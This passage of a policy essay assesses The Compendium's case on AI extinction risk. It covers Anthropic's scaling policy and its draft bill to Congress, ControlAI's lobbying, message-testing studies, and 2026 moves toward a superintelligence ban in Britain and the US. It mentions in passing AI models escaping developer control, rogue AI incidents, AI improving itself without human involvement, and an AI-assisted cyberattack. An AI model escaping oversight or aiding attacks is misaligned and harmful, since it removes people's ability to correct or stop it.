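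The Compendium was right to warn about amendments, because Anthropic withdrew its most important promise before keeping it became very expensive. The withdrawal does not prove bad faith, and some later revisions made the policy stricter. Since April, for example, the Long-Term Benefit Trust has been able to request an outside review of a Risk Report.

Karnofsky also concedes much of the larger argument in his defence. He does not believe that any leading company will slow down significantly on its own because of a policy like this, and he says a voluntary pause was never one of his main goals. If he is right, scaling policies can make the race less dangerous but cannot restrain it. The policies excused the race to the extent that people tolerated it because they thought Anthropic had promised to stop. It is much harder to establish how many people tolerated it for that reason.

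### Anthropic's bill in Congress

If companies cannot safely slow down alone, they have a strong reason to want a law that applies to all of them. Williams and Freund thought Anthropic was doing less to get such a law than its own reasoning required. On 16 October 2026, Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. A spokesperson said the bill reflected proposals the company had been advocating since June.

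The bill would make some voluntary practices compulsory. Independent evaluators would register with the US Commerce Department and periodically assess AI developers and their most advanced models. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the developers could pay the evaluators as long as the payment did not depend on the results. Evaluators who found an imminent danger would have to report it within 72 hours.

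The government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. As Hashim explains, the Commerce Department would also have to persuade a federal court, which would not defer to the department or the evaluators. The court would have to consider how blocking the model could harm the developer, its users and the public.

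Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, said the bill made him "viscerally angry". He pointed out that it did not tell the court to consider the harm of leaving a dangerous model on the market. The bill would also override state laws on frontier AI and prevent state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. He concluded that it would probably make a dangerous model harder to stop than it is under existing law.

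Charlie Bullock of LawAI objected that evaluators would not need a licence and would compete to offer the cheapest and least bothersome audits. The main rival bill, the FRONTIER Act, introduced in July, sets standards for evaluators. Under Anthropic's draft, the Commerce Department could never set such standards or define what counts as a safe model.

Hashim credits the draft with better provisions than the FRONTIER Act on company security, models that escape control and automated AI research. He also notes that the executive branch had targeted Anthropic. A company in that position has good reason to want a court to check a hostile official, but this does not explain why the court should have to weigh only the harms of blocking a model.

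The bill is the best support for The Compendium's argument about the burden of proof. In February, Anthropic recommended that developers make a strong argument for the safety of their most dangerous models, and that third parties judge whether it was good enough. The October draft instead requires the government to prove the danger. The bill fits less well with The Compendium's picture of competitors who "fight tooth and nail to keep building", since Anthropic was asking Congress for mandatory evaluations of its own models.

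After the criticism, Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, said the language on overriding state laws was "not precise enough" and that the company would revise it. He suggested that Anthropic would address some of the other complaints in future policy proposals.

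## The call for civic action and the evidence on whether it works

Anthropic promised to revise its bill after a few policy specialists publicly attacked it. Leahy and colleagues want far more people to apply pressure to stop the race altogether.

### What readers should do

The first version of The Compendium groups its advice under civics, communication and coordination. Akash, a sympathetic reader on LessWrong, described the suggested actions as posting on Twitter, talking to friends and family, and maybe making a website. Akash welcomed the specific suggestions, because people who admit that company policies and model tests are not enough often say they don't know what else to do.

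But Akash saw a mismatch between the Compendium's claims and its advice. The Compendium presents AI as the most important issue in the world and says almost everybody is approaching it wrongly, yet it advises readers "to post on Twitter and talk to your friends". Akash asked whether anyone should really leave a job at a prestigious research group for that. As more ambitious examples, Akash cited the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Dan Hendrycks, who Akash thought had recently achieved far more by talking to the public and governments than through their technical work. Akash also knew of about ten less famous people who had left technical research within the past year to help policymakers understand AI.

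The authors conceded most of this. They had written a closing section on how civics, communication and coordination add up to preventing extinction, but cut it because they couldn't make the point well enough before their deadline. They had written mainly for newcomers and asked people who already knew the field to contact them directly. They expected a second version to suggest bigger projects. One author, speaking personally, also called joining government "good and necessary", with two caveats.

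The cut section mattered a great deal because, without it, the first version asked people to do small things without explaining how those things would stop some of the world's richest companies.

ControlAI, Miotti's campaign group, has since published a fuller plan. *How to Help* proposes first designing policies against superintelligence and the technologies that lead to it, then convincing policymakers in key countries to adopt them. ControlAI has already written its policy proposals and says the remaining task is to scale up civic engagement. According to *How You Can Help*, most politicians don't know that AI could cause extinction, so they learn something new from every call or letter. Because a superintelligence built anywhere could kill everyone, the lawmakers who take up the cause must eventually get other countries to agree to a ban.

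This plan assumes that politicians who learn about a danger will do something about it. Kuperman (2026), in *Only Politics Can Prevent Extinction*, argues that they usually won't unless their seats are at risk. Most Americans have supported legal marijuana since 2013, but it is still illegal under federal law. Since 1999, more Americans have favoured ending the Cuban embargo than keeping it, but it is still in place. American regulators did not ban chrysotile, a form of asbestos known to cause cancer, until 2024. AI regulation also faces a lobby that has pledged enormous sums to election campaigns.

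Kuperman wrote the essay in reply to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who has long warned of extinction from AI and wants a strict global law against building it. Kuperman is less sure than Yudkowsky that AI will cause extinction, but thinks anyone who wants such a law needs a political movement to get it. The essay ends by promoting a campaign for Dustin Moskovitz, a Facebook co-founder, to become president.

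One commenter objected, using made-up numbers, that campaigners with a 10% chance of persuading whichever ordinary candidate wins shouldn't spend their effort on a 1% chance of electing an ally. Kuperman replied that campaigners can do both, and that most politicians won't care until they see that voters do.

Kuperman's examples are a problem for The Compendium, because in the marijuana and Cuba cases the public already agreed with the reformers. The political scientists Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page studied nearly 1,800 American policy questions and found that average citizens' wishes had almost no independent effect on government policy. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) gives a partial answer, citing research that elites and institutions mostly decide the issues voters rank low, and that campaigns on civil rights, the climate and guns changed the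 political agenda by making people care more. If this research is right, campaigners have to make AI a priority for voters as well as explain it to them.

### Unaware or unpersuaded

Another early reader of The Compendium thought it was wrong about why people don't discuss alignment. In this reader's opinion, people find the argument uncompelling, and a better-written version in a nicer format won't change that. The reader added that fewer than a dozen people turned up to protests by PauseAI, a group that campaigns against the development of more powerful AI. PauseAI has grown since then, but its biggest protest, in London in February 2026, drew only about 300 people.

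The polling doesn't fully support either side. Trippenbach and colleagues report that around 60% of people in various polls say they are concerned about losing control of AI, so many have evidently heard the warning. But people also think a catastrophe is unlikely, and they rank AI below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment. Few search online for "AI extinction".

Readers of The Compendium disagreed about how to reach such people. One said that family and friends nearly always assume a human-like AI would cooperate and follow ethical norms, and that the introduction should admit how crazy the danger sounds. An author replied that such hedging makes a writer seem more uncertain and defensive than he wants to. Another reader warned that opening with human evolution could put off 40% of Americans. A former creationist disagreed, saying that removing evolution would not win them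 over because most religious conservatives deny that humanity can go extinct.

### Testing the message

Trippenbach and colleagues tested messages about different AI risks on 1,063 people. Risks to jobs and to children had the most potential to mobilise them, and existential risk did worst in every demographic group. They suggest three psychological reasons:

- People avoid reminders of their own death.
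- They underestimate exponential growth, so forecasts of very rapid AI progress seem unrealistic.
- They engage less with dangers that resemble nothing in their own lives.

Nuclear war seems like a counterexample, since the 1983 film *The Day After* did influence the public. Trippenbach and colleagues reply that every schoolchild had seen pictures of Hiroshima and millions of people still remembered the Second World War. By that reasoning, warnings about AI should become more effective once people have seen AI do serious damage.

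In March 2026, Social Change Lab, a group that researches social movements, published a larger study, a preregistered randomised trial with 3,467 British adults. Participants read about AI harms, and the researchers measured their willingness to act. On the resulting index, environmental harms scored 100, job losses 58, harm to relationships 38 and extinction, which came last, 14. These scores compare topics with one another and are not percentages of readers willing to act. More than a quarter of participants also signed a real petition for AI regulation that the researchers offered them.

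The studies' results differed on jobs, which ranked near the top in one and well below the environment in the other. But extinction ranked last in both, so that result is probably not due to how one team worded its messages.

A message that ranks last can still have an effect. In experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain, Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi found that stories about existential risk made people more concerned about catastrophe without making them less concerned about immediate harms. This is encouraging for The Compendium's aim of informing people, though being concerned falls well short of campaigning. Both message tests took place before the rogue AI incidents and public resignations of summer and autumn 2026, which may have made the danger feel less abstract.

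The tests give little evidence about which laws people would demand. Someone who signs a petition because a data centre uses too much water has not asked for a ban on superintelligence, and may lose interest once the company builds somewhere else. Trippenbach and colleagues hope that everyday concerns will make AI a bigger political issue and so create demand for broader safeguards. One British case gives some support for this. After the death of a teenager, Molly Russell, her father campaigned against the harmful material that Instagram's algorithm had shown her. Parliament later passed the Online Safety Act, which covers far more than the content involved in her case.

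Yudkowsky and Nate Soares reject the tactic on the companion website to their book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In *Isn't it smarter to avoid talking about extinction?*, they argue that people who fear superintelligence but talk about jobs or water instead are being dishonest, that audiences notice, and that the approach has already backfired. This is a good objection to hiding one's real views, but it is weaker against a campaigner who also worries about jobs or water, or who starts with children's safety and then explains the larger danger openly.

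ControlAI also refuses to back moratoriums on data centres, since they would not prevent extinction. It therefore does without some of the best-organised opposition to the AI industry, the more than 800 American community groups fighting data centres, mostly over local concerns such as water and electricity. But environmental groups can start an alliance themselves. In *Congress: Sponsor the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the environmental group Food & Water Watch asks its supporters to demand a ban on superintelligence and gives the risk of human extinction as a reason.

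Lawmakers may respond to the extinction message differently from the people in these tests. A briefing gives them time to ask questions, and national security is part of their job. A campaign also needs to persuade only a few dozen of them to get a proposal onto the agenda, while a mass movement needs a message that works on a much larger share of the public. The *Cheat sheet*, a campaigner's guide based on ControlAI's material, recalls early warnings that "nobody will sign with the word extinction", but more than a hundred British lawmakers then signed with it.

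### ControlAI's campaign

ControlAI has turned The Compendium's advice into tools. Supporters can email, write to or phone their representatives in one to three minutes, or sign up for tasks that take five minutes a week. Americans can also join local chapters. ControlAI's staff brief lawmakers in person and ask them to take a public position.

ControlAI says in *Superintelligent AI* that it had briefed more than 400 lawmakers in the United States, Britain, Canada and Germany by August 2026. Andrea Miotti (2026), in *ControlAI 2025 Impact Report*, gave the number as 279 in March. The August page also lists more than 125 supporters among UK lawmakers and more than 30 in Canada. In June, ControlAI reported that citizens had used its tools to send over 195,000 messages asking for a ban on superintelligence, and that it had briefed more than 100 members of Congress and staff.

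*How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?*, by lgonza and a co-author, is the most detailed assessment. Both writers belong to Torchbearer Community, a volunteer group that some ControlAI staff founded, and they declare this conflict of interest. They also got some of their data from ControlAI. By their account, ControlAI began approaching UK politicians in December 2024 with no contacts and about three staff working on it. By 5 May 2026 it had held more than 160 meetings and collected 125 signatures, 93 from Westminster and 32 from the devolved legislatures. About 48.5% of the politicians who did not already support the campaign signed after a meeting.

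That is a high rate for such an unfamiliar cause, but politicians who agree to a meeting are probably more open-minded than those who don't, and there was no comparison group. The statement they signed is also milder than ControlAI's own position, since it does not call for a ban. It mentions the risk of extinction, says superintelligent AI would compromise national and global security, and calls on the government to keep its promise of binding regulation for the most powerful systems.

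lgonza and the co-author compared the campaign with eight others and rank it at or near the top for speed. Zero Hour, a climate campaign, took about five and a half years to get 246 parliamentarians. But the People's Pledge, which wanted a referendum on the European Union, signed up 87 MPs in about a year. Only about half of ControlAI's 93 supporters at Westminster were MPs, and it needed 16 months to get them. The People's Pledge had famous backers and a public that already agreed with it, so ControlAI may still have done more with less. It just wasn't faster at recruiting MPs.

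The most important figure in the assessment for The Compendium is the number of signatures that ordinary citizens' emails produced. ControlAI's British subscribers had sent politicians more than 10,000 emails, and lgonza and the co-author estimate that these directly produced five to ten signatures, or roughly one for every 1,000 to 2,000 emails. That is less than a tenth of all the signatures. Most of the emails were sent after mid-2025, and they may have helped in ways that are harder to count, such as making a politician more willing to accept a meeting. But the British results are mainly evidence that three skilled professionals can persuade lawmakers.

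The best evidence for mass participation is the Big Ask, a climate campaign that Friends of the Earth launched in 2005. Around 200,000 people wrote to their MPs, 412 MPs signed a parliamentary motion, and in 2008 Parliament passed the world's first binding national climate law. But Friends of the Earth had far more staff than ControlAI. It also had a coalition of over 100 organisations and a public that already accepted the problem. Signing a motion also commits an MP to very little.

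AI companies have better access to government ministers than ControlAI does. lgonza and the co-author counted at least 530 AI-related meetings between British ministers and the industry or its allies from late 2024 to the end of 2025, and about one for ControlAI. They admit the comparison is uneven, because ControlAI focuses on ordinary members of Parliament and nobody publishes a list of their meetings.

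### Political results in 2026

The campaign's clearest influence on legislation is an amendment to a British cybersecurity bill, proposed in March 2026 by the Labour MP Alex Sobel and 11 co-sponsors. The amendment would let a minister order the shutdown of data centres or AI systems in an emergency. ControlAI, which Sobel supports, helped draft it.

On 8 September Sobel introduced a separate bill to ban the development, deployment and operation of artificial superintelligence in Britain. Three days later more than 70 MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers, asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to support it, in a letter published by ControlAI. The government called the bill the wrong approach, Stan (2026) reports in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*. Sobel had used a procedure that gives an ordinary MP a few minutes to argue for a new law, and such bills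 rarely pass without government help. Still, the letter went further than the earlier statement, which did not mention a ban.

In the United States, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September. According to ABC News' *Sen. Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence, create Dept. of AI* (2026), it would also pause the development of advanced AI and create a new government department. On the day ABC News reported the bill, Miotti (2026) urged governments not to wait for another warning shot in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*. ControlAI had been briefing Congress for more than a year, but that alone doesn't show that it influenced the bill.

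Wu (2026), in *Progressive Democrats push superintelligence ban*, quotes Sanders as saying, "Candidates have got to start talking about it now". This is the electoral pressure that Kuperman called for, but it comes from one wing of American politics, while ControlAI has tried to stay strictly non-partisan. If voters come to see a ban as a left-wing cause, Republicans will find it harder to support. Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'superintelligence' ban would criminalize today's AI* (2026) also criticizes the bill's drafting, arguing that, by the sponsors' own account, AI already in use has the traits the bill would prohibit. A ban has to define superintelligence before anyone has built it, and a definition broad enough to stop companies early may cover products that people already rely on.

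The most prominent political statement came on 30 November, when Burnham told a parliamentary committee that humans must always keep control of AI. He warned that AI might soon improve itself with little or no human involvement. According to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), he will chair a new cabinet committee on AI and use Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of major economies, to seek an international agreement. It would rest on four principles:

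- People can tell when AI is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about risks and quick to report incidents.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
- AI serves good purposes and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

Burnham was now voicing one of the campaigners' main fears, but the official account doesn't mention any campaign group. It attributes his concern to conversations with the AI Security Institute and the heads of AI companies, including Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. The institute had also written to him that current safety methods have "significant limitations", according to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). A recent cyberattack on the Department for Work and Pensions, which he believed AI had assisted, made the danger more immediate.

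ControlAI says it briefed the prime minister's office, but lgonza and the co-author had already reported that briefing in May. Burnham had been in office for only about four months when Barker (2026) wrote about his plans in December in *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?*. ControlAI must therefore have briefed his predecessor's staff, though some officials may have stayed on. On the public record, the government's own AI testers influenced the speech much more directly, which supports Muehlhauser's view that patient work behind the scenes gets results.

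The September letter asked Burnham to use the G20 presidency to pursue an international agreement, and he has now promised to seek one. But the letter's signatories wanted a ban on superintelligence, while his four principles would let companies keep building more powerful AI as long as people remained in control of it.
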